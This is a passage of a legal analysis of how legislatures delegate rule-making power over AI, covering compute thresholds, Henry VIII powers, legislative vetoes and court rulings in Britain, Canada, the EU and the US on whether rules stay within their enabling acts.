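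A drafter may choose a one-way power because it guarantees small developers that no official will extend the duties to models trained with less compute, and some legislators may not vote for the bill without that guarantee. But an act could reassure them and still allow the threshold to be lowered. It could let the regulator choose any figure between 10^25 and 10^27, or require legislative approval only for a decrease. Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission both add uses to the high-risk list and remove them, with a different test for each. To remove a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses a significant risk and that its removal will not reduce the overall level of protection.

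### Deadlines and expiry dates

The July bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to issue the rules on frameworks, licensing and significant changes. All three must go through notice and comment, the American procedure in which an agency publishes a draft, invites comments and answers them. Finishing in 180 days would be quick even for an established agency. The LessWrong post *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* observes that the Under Secretary would be starting without one. The bill creates the office in a single line of its definitions.

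If an act sets a deadline for a rule, people who want the rule can ask a federal court to order a late agency to act. Missing the deadline does not usually end the agency's power, so a late rule is still valid unless the act provides otherwise. The delay is most likely to hurt those waiting for the rule. Large developers, for example, would have a year from enactment to publish a framework that meets the Under Secretary's requirements. If the rule setting those requirements took eleven months, they would have one month to read it and comply.

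SB 1047 dealt with delay better. If the agency had not set new thresholds by January 2027, the original ones would have stayed in force until it did. Such a default takes one sentence to draft and removes most of the pressure to issue a bad rule on time. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, allows 18 months before most of its measures take effect. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the strongest of the current federal proposals but consider this delay its biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. The draft softens the delay by allowing emergency halting orders almost immediately. This seems sensible, since an order against one dangerous model doesn't need a finished set of general rules.

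Expiry dates prompt a legislature to reconsider the powers it has delegated. The Commission's powers under the AI Act last five years from August 2024. They then renew automatically for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, objects at least three months before the period ends. The Commission must report on its use of the powers beforehand. Automatic renewal makes an accidental lapse unlikely, but it also lets inattentive legislators renew a power without discussing it.

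An act should also state what happens to existing rules when the power to make them expires. If they expire too, developers lose rules they have spent years complying with. If they survive, nobody can amend them, so a compute threshold stays at its last figure as the technology changes, which may be worse than having no threshold.

### Henry VIII powers and skeleton bills

Most clauses that let a regulator change a statutory threshold are small Henry VIII powers, because they let an official rewrite the legislature's own words. Examples include the Commission's powers under Articles 7 and 51(3) and the FRONTIER Act's power to raise its thresholds. The name comes from the *Statute of Proclamations* of 1539, which gave some of Henry VIII's proclamations the force of an act of Parliament. A power to change one figure is quite modest, despite the name's suggestion of tyranny. A drafter can also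 avoid creating a Henry VIII power by leaving the figure out of the statute. SB 1047 defined the models it would cover from 2027 by whatever compute figure the agency determined, so the agency could set a new figure without amending the statute. The agency has the same freedom either way, and legislators who object to Henry VIII powers on principle may not notice the second version.

Wide powers to amend legislation deserve suspicion. If ministers can amend "any enactment" as they consider appropriate, they could remove the limits on their own power. Drafters guard against this by excluding some uses of the power. The *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* let British ministers amend acts of Parliament to correct laws that would stop working after Brexit. They could not use the power to impose taxes, create serious criminal offences or amend the Human Rights Act, and it expired at the end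 of 2022. An AI statute with a similar power might bar ministers from using it to amend the statute's penalties, its definition of harm or the clause that grants the power.

A bill that contains very little can delegate just as much without amending anything. British critics call these skeleton bills. In *Democracy Denied?* (2021), the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee complained that Parliament has to approve such bills before anyone knows what they will do. Ministers often reply that they need flexibility, which is sometimes true, but in some cases the government has not decided on its policy. The committee later made the same complaint about the bill that became the *Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025*, which leaves most product-safety rules to regulations.

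Canada's proposed *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* delegated more than most AI bills. It imposed its main duties on "high-impact" systems, which it defined as systems that meet the criteria in the regulations. No regulations existed yet, so a member of Parliament reading the bill could not tell whether it covered a hiring tool, a search engine or neither. The government later proposed to name particular classes of system, but the bill died in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended. Canadian courts would probably have accepted the delegation, but it made the bill hard to defend politically. Nobody could judge whether the bill was too strict or too lax, so companies had reason to fear harsh rules and campaigners had reason to fear weak ones.

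### Approval, veto and revocation

A legislature that delegates a power may keep some control over each rule made under it. The important question is what happens to a rule if the legislature does nothing.

In Britain, Parliament's control over a rule depends on which procedure the enabling act prescribes. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve the rule, normally before it takes effect. Under the negative procedure, the rule becomes law unless either House votes against it, usually within 40 days. In urgent cases, some acts allow a minister to make a rule at once and seek approval within a few weeks. Neither House can normally amend a rule, so members who dislike one detail must accept or reject the whole, and they almost always accept it. The House of Commons last rejected a rule of this kind in 1979. The affirmative procedure does guarantee a debate, and ministers may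 write a rule more carefully if they know they will have to explain it.

The EU gives its legislators a stronger version of the negative procedure. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, a delegated act takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. An objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament, or a qualified majority in the Council. Each body can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, though this leaves existing delegated acts in force. The Parliament and the Council block very few acts. The Commission has to consult national experts before adopting a delegated act, and that may settle many disputes before a formal objection is necessary.

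The US Congress cannot copy this arrangement. From the 1930s it often delegated a power on condition that one or both of its houses, or sometimes a committee, could cancel the result, a device known as a "legislative veto". *INS v. Chadha* (1983) arose after the House of Representatives voted to reverse the Attorney General's decision to suspend the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president.

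The Court struck out the veto and left the Attorney General's power in place. Drafters who rely on a veto to control a broad power therefore risk giving the agency more freedom than Congress intended, because a court may remove the veto and keep the rest.

Some vetoes survived in practice. *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes how the Pentagon still asks congressional committees for permission to move money between programmes, although they have had no legal power to refuse since 1983. Its requests rose from about 40 a year to nearly 70 after the judgment. The committees write the Pentagon's budget and governing legislation every year, so they can soon punish officials who ignore them. An AI regulator would have less reason to defer to a committee that writes one AI statute in a decade.

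Congress's main substitute is the Congressional Review Act of 1996. An agency must send each new rule to Congress, which can reject it by a joint resolution under a fast procedure that avoids a filibuster in the Senate. The president must sign the resolution, or Congress must override a veto, and presidents rarely want to cancel their own administration's rules. Congress used the procedure successfully only once before 2017, then sixteen times in 2017 and 2018, soon after the presidency changed hands.

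The *Congressional Review Act* works badly for compute thresholds. After Congress rejects a rule, the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same" form unless a later statute allows it. If Congress rejected a threshold of 5 × 10^26, lawyers could not be sure whether a threshold of 8 × 10^26 would count as substantially the same rule. A cautious agency might never propose another figure. A drafter can prevent this by adding a sentence that lets the agency propose a different figure after a rejection.

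Congress could also require both houses to pass a major rule and the president to sign it before it takes effect. This satisfies *Chadha* because the approval is itself a statute. But it gives up most of the speed that justified the delegation, and if Congress is too busy to update a threshold itself, it may also be too busy to approve the regulator's update.

### Templates for express delegation

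The Foundation for American Innovation's August 2026 article argues that congressional committees should adopt a standard clause for delegating power. It responds to the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes but still allowed Congress to grant agencies discretion expressly. The article notes that two years after the decision, no committee or drafting office had changed how it writes delegations.

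Under the proposed template, the Secretary "shall" issue regulations on a specific subject, covering at least certain listed matters. The final rules are due within 18 months, and the rulemaking power ends after ten years unless Congress renews it. A committee could, without a new statute, require this form in every bill it reports and include in its report on each bill an inventory of the rules it believes the bill authorises.

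The template would make it much easier to tell whether Congress delegated anything, who received the power and when it ends. It would help less in disputes over how far the power extends. It has no place for a purpose or for criteria, and because the listed matters are only a minimum, the outer limit depends entirely on how the drafter describes the subject. "Standards for frontier AI safety" would fit the template and leave most of the hard questions open. The inventory could also weaken the agency's position in court. A committee report is not law, but if it left out a rule that the agency later made, a challenger would cite the omission as evidence that Congress had not authorized the rule.

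Montana law requires every delegation of rule-making power to include specific guidelines on "what the rules may and may not contain". Requiring drafters to state what the rules may not contain is unusual and useful, since drafters often list what they want and leave readers to infer the limits. The state's drafting manual also requires a bill's title to mention any rule-making power the bill grants, so legislators cannot easily miss it.

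When Maine's legislature delegates rulemaking power, it decides how closely it will review the resulting rules. Each grant of power must classify the rules under it as "routine technical" or "major substantive". An agency can adopt routine rules without returning to the legislature, but it must first submit major ones, which take effect if the legislature does not act. To reject a major rule, the legislature must pass a resolve and the governor must sign it. The procedure resembles the *Congressional Review Act*, except that a major rule cannot take effect until the review is over. In an AI statute, this classification would force drafters to argue about a question they usually avoid, which is whether a compute threshold is a technical setting or a decision about who has to obey the law. The format of a safety report is clearly routine, but a threshold that decides whether dozens of companies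 need a licence is not, even though it is a single number.

The EU has standardised its clauses most thoroughly. A 2016 agreement between its institutions contains model wording for the scope of each power, its duration, revocation, consultation with experts and the period for objections. Because the clauses follow a pattern, the EU can keep a public register of the powers in each law and the acts the Commission has adopted under them. The European Parliament pressed for about twenty years to get this. However, standard wording does not make a power precise. The phrase "when necessary" in Article 51(3) is as open as many American clauses, and a standard clause on duration does not narrow it.

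### How broad to make the power

Narrow powers go out of date, while broad ones are easier to challenge. Both problems are serious, but people notice the second sooner. When a broad rule goes too far, a developer with money at stake goes to court within weeks. There may be no rule to challenge, and nobody with a reason to sue, if a narrow power leaves a dangerous model uncovered. Drafters who hear mainly from litigants will therefore tend to worry too much about breadth.

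An AI regulator that relied on an implied power to define "frontier model" could struggle to defend its definition in court, as the Department of Energy might now with a far less important term. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes an American energy statute that told the department to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" but didn't expressly let it refine the definition. In 2010 the department included motors of up to three horsepower. A trade association argued that motors above one horsepower were not small, but it lost in 2011 because the court deferred to the department's reading. Without that deference, the department would probably have a harder time today.

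An express power can still be too narrow, as the same paper points out. If an act lets an agency update only the quantity of training compute, the agency may be unable to respond if a breakthrough makes another factor more important. The supercomputer export controls of the 1990s ran into a similar problem. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, gave the Commerce Department a broader power. It directed the department to define "the set of technical conditions" that would trigger reporting duties, and set compute thresholds to apply in the meantime. The department could have replaced compute with another measure.

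The draft SAFE AI Act would grant a larger power. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, require companies to adhere to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which could let officials slow down a whole industry. The draft names this power explicitly, which should help rebut an argument that Congress never meant to grant it. A challenger would do better to question whether the act gives enough guidance on how fast is too fast.

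The best compromise is probably to give the regulator a wide choice of means and a narrow choice of ends. Congress or a parliament can decide which harms justify regulation, and that decision will not go out of date when algorithms improve. The choice of proxy will. A clause on these lines might read:

> The regulator must specify by regulation the models to which this Part applies. It may use training compute, the results of capability tests or another measurable property. It must choose the measure and level that best identify models able to cause a catastrophic harm, as defined in section 2, and must publish its evidence. It may not specify a model on any other ground. Until the first regulation takes effect, this Part applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

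This clause lets the regulator lower the threshold or stop using compute as the measure. It also states what the rules may not do and sets a default in case the regulator is late in making them. The definition of catastrophic harm gives courts a purpose they can apply, provided the drafter makes it as specific as the one in the July FRONTIER bill.

This approach also has drawbacks. A developer cannot know before training how a model will score on a test that the regulator has yet to choose, so the act would need a notice period. The FRONTIER Act's is 180 days, and its new thresholds would affect only duties that arise after that. The words "best identify" are also more demanding than they look. Tests of dangerous capabilities are still unreliable, so a developer just above the threshold could find an expert to testify that another test would have been better. A drafter who wanted to discourage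 such cases could replace "best" with "reasonably", but that would give the regulator more room to choose carelessly.

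## Whether a rule is within the power in Britain, Canada and the European Union

A developer that objects to a regulator's rule can ask a court whether the enabling clause allowed it. British judges decide for themselves what the clause means. Canadian judges ask whether the rule-maker could reasonably have read the clause as allowing the rule, which makes a challenge harder to win. EU judges enforce the limits of the Commission's powers strictly but rarely interfere with its choices inside those limits, so a case there can depend on whether the challenger alleges that the Commission exceeded its powers or chose badly within them.

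### Text and purpose in Britain

British ministers often defend a rule by arguing that it serves the aims of the act, but the UK Supreme Court rejected that argument in *R (on the application of The Public Law Project) v Lord Chancellor* (2016). An act of 2012 lists the kinds of civil case in which the state will pay for a lawyer, such as homelessness and domestic violence, and section 9 lets the Lord Chancellor "vary or omit services" on the list by order. In 2013 Chris Grayling, then Lord Chancellor, proposed an order with a residence test. With some exceptions, it would have denied civil legal aid to anyone who was not lawfully resident in Britain or its territories, or who had never lived there lawfully for 12 months in a row. Public Law Project, a legal charity, argued that section 9 did not give him the power to do this, and all seven judges agreed.

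Lord Neuberger started with the wording of the section, and read omitting a service as ending funding for a kind of case. Grayling's order would have kept funding the same kinds of case but excluded some people, for a reason unconnected with their claim or their need for help. Lord Neuberger accepted that the words could "just about" cover this, but it was not their natural meaning. The rest of the act supported this reading. Section 11 dealt with which individuals qualify, using criteria such as their means and their prospects of success, and the government conceded that it could not have made the order under that section.

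The government also relied on section 41, under which an order may refer to services for "a particular class of individual". Neuberger treated this as an ancillary power, which could help the Lord Chancellor use section 9 but could not enlarge it. The government argued that the order shared the act's purpose of saving money and directing legal aid to the most deserving. He thought this broadly true but far too general, because the act directed legal aid according to the importance of the issue and the person's need, and a residence test was a wholly different sort of criterion.

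Both arguments are likely to reappear in disputes over AI rules. Many statutes let a regulator make "incidental" or "supplementary" provision, and a regulator can claim that almost any rule about AI serves safety. On Neuberger's reasoning, neither argument would be enough to bring a rule within the power. If an act let a minister vary a list of high-risk uses of AI, the minister probably could not use that power to exempt British-owned companies, because the exemption would depend on who owns the company rather than on how the AI is used.

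Grayling's order would have amended the statute, so section 9 was a Henry VIII power. When the scope of such a power is in doubt, British judges choose the narrower reading. They reason that Parliament rarely means to let ministers rewrite its acts, and that it examines subordinate rules only briefly. But in an earlier case that Neuberger cited, Lord Bingham warned judges not to narrow a clear power by reading it artificially.

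Neuberger also quoted a textbook, *Craies on Legislation*, for the point that the more general the words of a power, the more likely it is that a rule within their literal meaning is still outside what the legislature intended. A drafter who adds "any" and "as the minister considers appropriate" may therefore widen the power less than expected. A British court could not strike down a power to make "such rules as it considers necessary for safe AI", but it would probably read the power more narrowly than its literal meaning.

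### Rights that general words do not remove

Judges read a power most narrowly when a rule threatens a basic right, even if the power does not amend a statute. A 2007 act provided that the Lord Chancellor "may by order prescribe fees" for various tribunals. Public Law for Everyone's *Unison in the Supreme Court* (2017) describes this wording as innocuous. Employment tribunals had always been free until 2013, when Chris Grayling, then Lord Chancellor, introduced fees of £390 for simple claims and £1,200 for others, such as unfair dismissal, with reductions for the poorest. Claims fell by about two-thirds. UNISON, a trade union, challenged the fees, and in 2017 the UK Supreme Court unanimously held them unlawful.

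Lord Reed held that the power to set fees had an implied limit, even though its wording set no maximum, because people have a constitutional right of access to the courts and only clear words in a statute can take it away. Fees were outside the power if they created a real risk of effectively preventing some people from bringing claims. Even fees that people could manage to pay would be unlawful if they interfered with access more than was reasonably necessary to achieve a legitimate aim.

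The government argued that the challenge must fail because no one had given evidence that they could not afford a claim. Reed disagreed, holding that a real risk that fees would prevent access to justice was enough and that the fall in claims was strong evidence of that risk. In one of his hypothetical examples, the parents of two children both worked full-time on the minimum wage, and the family already had £231 a month less than researchers thought necessary for an acceptable standard of living. The government replied that they could save the fee in about a month by not buying clothes or anything else it thought inessential. Reed held that a fee is not affordable if a family can pay it only by giving up ordinary and reasonable spending. A fee could also prevent access to justice by making a claim pointless, because few people would pay £390 to pursue £500 when only half of successful claimants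 received their award in full.

The fees failed the second test too. The government wanted users to pay more of the tribunals' costs, and assumed that higher fees would raise more money. It expected to recover about a third of the costs, but recovered only 13% after reductions for poorer claimants. Lower fees might have raised just as much by deterring fewer people.

An AI developer could not simply use this argument against an expensive licence, because there is no constitutional right to train a model. It would have a much better case against a high fee for appealing a licence refusal to a tribunal. British judges also protect freedom of expression in this way, so a general power to make safety rules might not allow a regulator to stop researchers publishing their findings about a model.

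### Redefining "serious"

AI statutes often let someone define a word in the act, such as "high-impact" or "frontier". The High Court's *R (Liberty) v. SSHD* (2024) and the Court of Appeal's *R (National Council for Civil Liberties) v Secretary of State* (2025), both on protest law, show how far such a power extends. Under the Public Order Act 1986, the police may impose conditions on a march or assembly if they reasonably believe that it may cause "serious disruption to the life of the community". Anyone who knowingly breaks a condition commits a crime. In 2022 Parliament added examples of serious disruption, including a "significant delay" to urgent deliveries and a "prolonged disruption" of access to essential goods. It also let the Home Secretary amend these examples to make provision "about the meaning" of the phrase.

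The Home Secretary used the power in June 2023, after climate protesters blocked major roads. Under her regulations, delays and disruptions of these kinds counted as serious if they were "more than minor". Liberty, a civil liberties group, asked the High Court to quash the regulations and won.

On appeal, the government argued that Parliament had let the minister choose any definition that the word "serious" could bear as a matter of language. Lord Justice Underhill said that the word could not bear the government's definition, because "minor" connotes a low threshold and "serious" a high one. He added that the government would have lost even if its definition had been linguistically possible. The threshold was fundamental to the balance that Parliament had struck between protesters and everyone else, so Parliament was unlikely to have let a minister change it by regulation, particularly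 when the right to protest was at stake and a breach was a crime. Because the power was also a Henry VIII power, any ambiguity about its extent counted against the minister.

The government's best point was that Parliament itself had used "more than minor" to define serious disruption in the Public Order Act 2023, which created offences such as locking oneself to an object. Underhill answered that Parliament can give a word an unusual meaning in its own acts, but that this does not authorise a minister to do the same. This is a good answer, though it means that a minister cannot safely copy a definition from one act into rules made under another.

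The power to define was still useful. The High Court accepted the parts of the regulations that let the police consider the combined effect of several protests, and the Court of Appeal accepted a definition of "community" that covered any group of people the march affected, wherever they lived. Each settled a real uncertainty about a word while keeping to its ordinary range of meaning. This matched what the minister responsible for the bill had told Parliament in 2021, that the threshold would be "clarified, not changed". Both courts treated her statement as confirming their reading. A reassurance that ministers give legislators to obtain a power may therefore limit how they can use it.

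A British AI act might place duties on "highly capable" models and let a minister define the phrase. A threshold of 10^26 training operations would be easy to defend, but 10^21 would be hard to defend because OpenAI used roughly that much computing in 2019 to train GPT-2, which nobody would now call highly capable. A court would probably leave the minister a wide choice between these figures. It would also have less reason to read the power narrowly than in Liberty's case, where the rules restricted a fundamental right. The ordinary meaning of "highly capable" would still limit the minister's choice.

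### Why Parliament's approval did not save the rules

Both Houses of Parliament had approved the protest regulations, by 277 votes to 217 in the Commons and 177 to 141 in the Lords. The government argued that these votes clearly expressed Parliament's will and that judges should give them great weight.

The High Court gave Parliament's approval of the regulation no weight. Members of Parliament cannot amend a regulation as they can a bill, and they spend far less time on it, so judges treat it as the minister's act even after Parliament has approved it. Approval is a condition for using the power and does not enlarge it. When judges find that a regulation exceeds the power, they are enforcing a statute that Parliament passed through its full process against a minister who has gone beyond it. The UK Supreme Court had already taken the same position on Grayling's legal aid order.

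The High Court also refused to vary its approach according to how thoroughly Parliament had debated the regulations, so a longer debate doesn't help a minister defend them in court. Courts have no reliable way to judge how thorough a debate was, and doing so might breach the Bill of Rights of 1689, which stops them from questioning proceedings in Parliament.

Liberty also argued that the government could not lawfully use regulations to make almost the same changes that the House of Lords had rejected in February 2023, when the government tried to add them to a bill. The court disagreed, holding that the government would have been free to use the power if the regulations had been within it, because Parliament had created the power and then followed its own procedure. Liberty's other complaint was that the Home Secretary had sought the views of the police but not of protesters. The High Court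 agreed, but the Court of Appeal did not, so the regulations were struck down only because they exceeded the power.

### Canada's move to reasonableness

Canadian challengers faced a much harder test until 2024. In *Katz Group Canada v. Ontario* (2013), pharmacy chains challenged regulations that stopped them from selling their own brands of generic drugs, which Ontario feared would keep drug prices high. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the regulations. It held that a court could strike down a regulation as inconsistent with its statutory purpose only if the regulation was "irrelevant", "extraneous" or "completely unrelated" to that purpose. Almost any regulation has some connection with its act's aims, and Torys' *Ready to reverse a rule or regulation?* (2024) describes the test as having made challenges "dramatically more difficult".

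In its 2019 *Vavilov* decision, the Supreme Court of Canada made reasonableness the usual standard for reviewing official decisions, but left unclear whether this replaced the *Katz* test for regulations. Alberta's Court of Appeal kept applying *Katz*, while the Federal Court of Appeal switched to reasonableness. The Supreme Court settled the disagreement in November 2024 with *Auer* and its companion case, *TransAlta*. *SCC elaborates on framework, scope for judicial review of regs* (Schmitz, 2024) reports that all nine judges chose reasonableness.

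They did not discard everything in *Katz*. Gowling WLG's *The Supreme Court ends debate over the standard of review for regulations* notes that the Court reaffirmed a number of its principles, of which there are four:

- A subordinate rule must be consistent with the specific provisions of the enabling act and with its overall purpose.
- Courts presume that the rule is valid. The challenger must prove otherwise, and if the rule has two possible meanings, judges prefer the one that keeps it within the power.
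- Judges read both the rule and the enabling act broadly, in the light of their purpose.
- Judges do not consider whether the rule is necessary, wise or effective in practice.

Reasonableness review also requires a judge to compare the rule more closely with the law that governs it. The judge looks at the words of the enabling act, any other relevant statutes and common-law rules, and the ordinary principles for interpreting legislation, and asks whether the rule-maker could reasonably have thought that they allowed the rule. The more precise the words, the fewer reasonable readings they leave. The judge considers the rule's effects only to help decide whether the legislature could have authorised a rule that had them.

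Governments rarely explain why they think a regulation is within their power. Blake observes in *Judicial review of a regulation* that any reasons they publish mostly concern policy, which the courts do not review. The Court held that missing reasons do not prevent review. Judges can often infer the reasoning from impact statements and similar documents, or can examine the rule itself.

The Divorce Act, at issue in *Auer*, required the child-support guidelines to reflect a principle that both parents must support their children according to their relative abilities to pay. The guidelines mostly set payments from the paying parent's income and the number of children. Roland Auer, the father, objected that they ignored what the mother earned. The Court found that the cabinet could reasonably have assumed that the other parent would spend a similar share of their own income on the children.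 The assumption may be crude, but it gave some effect to the principle, and the Act let the cabinet decide how to do so.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *TransAlta Generation Partnership v. Alberta* (2024) concerned a rule that openly treated one group worse than others. TransAlta had agreed to stop emissions from its coal-fired power stations by the end of 2030 in return for payments from the province. The agreement shortened the stations' useful lives, which would normally have reduced their value for municipal tax, but Alberta's guidelines did not allow a reduction for this. TransAlta relied on the common-law prohibition on administrative discrimination. Daly's *Discriminatory Regulations* explains that this is a technical term covering any rule that draws distinctions between people. Such a rule is invalid unless the enabling act authorises the distinction expressly or by necessary implication.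 The Court held that the guidelines did discriminate, but that a power to set standards for valuing different kinds of property necessarily implied a power to distinguish between them.

A compute threshold discriminates in the same sense, since it places duties on one developer but not on its smaller rivals. An act that requires a regulator to set a threshold clearly authorises this discrimination. It is less clear whether it would also let the regulator impose heavier duties on developers who publish their models' weights, so a careful drafter would provide for that expressly.

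It is hard to say how much easier challenges have become. McCarthy Tétrault's *Supreme Court of Canada lowers the bar for striking down unreasonable regulations* (2024) concludes that they are now less burdensome, but Auer and TransAlta both lost their challenges. The change matters most for a rule that serves the act's purpose but goes beyond its words. A judge applying *Katz* might have upheld Harwick's ban on street trading because it was not "completely unrelated" to the town's power over noise. Under *Auer*, the flower seller could win by showing that no reasonable reading of "regulating noise" covers closing a silent stall.

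Canadian judges still leave a rule-maker more room than British judges do. In Liberty's case, the British government argued that it could choose any definition the statute's words could support, which is quite close to the Canadian approach. The government might also have lost in Canada, because "more than minor" is such a poor definition of "serious", but the result would have been less certain.

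### A general power and a specific by-law

A very general power can support a specific rule that the legislature never mentioned. The leading Canadian example is *Spraytech v. Hudson* (2001). In 1991 Hudson, a town near Montreal, made a by-law that banned cosmetic uses of pesticides, such as on lawns, but allowed others, such as purifying water. It then prosecuted two lawn-care companies. No statute specifically gave Quebec's towns power over pesticides, so Hudson relied on a general power to make by-laws for "peace, order, good government, health and general welfare".

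The Supreme Court upheld the by-law unanimously. Justice L'Heureux-Dubé explained that legislatures grant such powers because they cannot foresee every local problem, and towns would otherwise need a new statute for each one. But a judge must identify the by-law's real purpose and check that the general words cover it. Hudson wanted to protect its residents' health, which the clause mentions. The companies had provincial licences and the pesticides had federal approval, but neither conflicted with the by-law, because a company could obey all three sets of rules by not spraying where Hudson forbade it. L'Heureux-Dubé was also willing to let the town act before scientists were certain that the pesticides were harmful.

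In *Shell Canada v. Vancouver* (1994), by contrast, the city had refused to buy Shell's products until the company left South Africa, which was then under apartheid. The city had a general power to provide for its "good rule and government". Five of the nine judges held that it had exceeded its powers because it was trying to influence events abroad rather than serve its own residents.

A Canadian AI regulator with a general power to protect public health and safety could therefore make rules on subjects that nobody foresaw when the act passed, such as companion chatbots that encourage self-harm. It would struggle to use the same power to help Canadian developers compete. *Spraytech* is consistent with *Public Law Project*, where general words in section 41 did not help the Lord Chancellor. Hudson's clause was a power in its own right, while section 41 only described how the Lord Chancellor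 could use powers that other sections granted.

### Supplementing and amending an EU law

Delegated acts under Article 290 may either "supplement" or "amend" an EU law. In 2016 the Court of Justice explained the difference in *Parliament v Commission* (C-286/14). The case concerned a law on funding for transport, energy and telecommunications networks. The law let the Commission adopt delegated acts "detailing" the priorities for transport funding, and the Commission did this by adding a new part to an annex of the law. The European Parliament objected to the change in the law's text, not to the priorities, because the Commission only had a power to add details.

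The Court agreed and annulled the delegated act. When the Commission supplements a law, it adds detail on matters the legislature left open, and must comply with the whole of the law. When it amends a law, it may change or remove non-essential provisions, so it need not comply with the provisions it is replacing. The legislature must choose which power to grant. The Court also required the Commission to put supplementary rules in a separate act, so that readers can tell which words came from the legislature and which from the Commission.

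The distinction matters even though the Commission could make the same rules in another document. An annex is part of the law, so material in it can look as if the legislature approved it. The distinction also prevents the Commission from gradually turning a power to fill gaps into a power to rewrite the law.

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission "amend" the thresholds at which a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk, and "supplement" benchmarks and indicators. The Commission could therefore replace the threshold of 10^25 operations in the text of the Act, but would have to put a new benchmark in a separate document. The benchmark would also have to fit the rest of Article 51, which classifies models by their "high-impact capabilities". The Commission could not add electricity consumption as a benchmark, for instance, unless it was a credible indicator of a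 model's capabilities.

### The vacuum cleaner test

*Dyson v Commission* shows how a court can annul a technical test because it measures the wrong thing. A 2010 EU directive required labels showing how much energy a product consumed "during use", and left the Commission to choose the test methods by delegated act. In 2013 the Commission adopted a method that tested vacuum cleaners with an empty bag or dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless machines, argued that other cleaners lose suction and consume more energy as they fill with dust. The test did not detect this, so the label could mislead buyers and gave manufacturers no reason to fix the problem.

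Dyson first lost in 2015, because the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, treated the case as an attack on the Commission's technical judgement. EU judges overturn such a judgement only for a manifest error, and the court found none. The Court of Justice of the European Union set most of that decision aside in 2017. It held that Dyson had in fact argued that the Commission had no power to adopt the test at all. How much discretion a law gives the Commission is a separate question from whether the Commission has stayed within the law's limits.

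The Court of Justice then explained that the directive required the method to measure energy performance in conditions as close as possible to actual use, which meant filling the receptacle to some level. The method also had to produce scientifically valid results and give consumers accurate information. The case returned to the General Court of the European Union, which ruled for Dyson in *Dyson v Commission* (2018). The Commission's method used an empty receptacle, so it did not meet the first requirement. According to the passages that Courthouse News quotes, the judges considered that finding "sufficient" to show that the Commission had disregarded an essential element of the enabling act.

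The Commission had a serious practical argument that laboratories could not yet reproduce the results of tests with dust. Its own regulation committed it to reviewing within five years whether a partly loaded test was feasible. But the court had decided that the directive required some dust, so it did not need to decide whether a good test with dust existed. The Commission could not lawfully keep its artificial test, and a realistic one might be unreliable. Vacuum cleaners lost their energy labels in January 2019, and five years later the Commission still had no replacement. Dyson also sued for damages, but the General Court of the European Union rejected the claim in *Dyson and Others v Commission* (2021) because the breach was not serious enough for compensation.

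### Benchmarks that do not resemble real use

Applying *Dyson* to AI is an inference, since the case was about household appliances and depended on the wording of one directive. But AI benchmarks often differ from real use in similar ways. Suppose a law tells a regulator to set a test for the risks an AI system poses "during use", and the regulator chooses multiple-choice questions, which the model answers without tools. Customers use the same model to browse the web, run code and send emails for hours at a time. The test leaves out the conditions that create most of the risk, much as the Commission's test left out the dust. A challenger would have a good argument that the regulator had exceeded its power, and would not have to prove a manifest error of technical judgement.

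The argument would be weaker if the test included tools but used simulated emails and websites. *Dyson* required test conditions as close as possible to real use, subject to the need for valid results. A regulator could fairly reply that it cannot test a model on real people's accounts, and that laboratories must be able to repeat the test. Under the court's reasoning, a regulator is most at risk when its test omits an important feature of real use altogether.

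Most of this depends on the words "during use" or similar words. The AI Act's test for systemic risk concerns what a model is capable of, and requires "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". Ordinary use may be a poor guide to capability, because finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon may require an evaluator to remove its safety training and spend days trying to get the best possible answer. Very few customers would do that, but a developer who challenged the test as unrealistic would probably lose. The developer would have a stronger argument that the method was not "appropriate" if the benchmark's questions had leaked into the training data, because the score would then partly measure memory.

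To reduce the risk of a gap like the one that followed *Dyson*, the act could require the test to reflect actual use "as far as is practicable with reproducible methods", and let the regulator use a simpler test until a realistic one is ready. The regulator would then have a lawful test even if it were imperfect, but would still have to explain which features of real use the test left out.

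## Whether a rule is within the power in the United States

For forty years, American judges accepted an agency's reading of its own powers if it was reasonable, much as Canadian judges do now. Since 2024 they have had to decide for themselves what the statute means, as British judges do. But a judge may decide that the statute leaves the choice to the agency. The outcome of a challenge to an AI rule will often depend on whether the enabling act gives the regulator that discretion.

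### From Chevron to Loper Bright

The older approach came from *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984). The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat a whole factory as one source, so a company could add polluting equipment without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court upheld this with a two-step test. A judge first asked whether Congress had directly settled the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judge thought another reading was better. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations of Law* (2024) explains that this deference typically applied if Congress had given the agency a general power to make binding rules.

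In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishermen challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats, and the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Chief Justice Roberts relied on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". The section requires judges to defer to agencies on policy but contains no such requirement for questions of law. Roberts held that an ambiguity is not a delegation, since Congress may have overlooked the question or failed to agree on an answer. He wrote that every statute has a best reading, and that if an interpretation "is not the best, it is not permissible".

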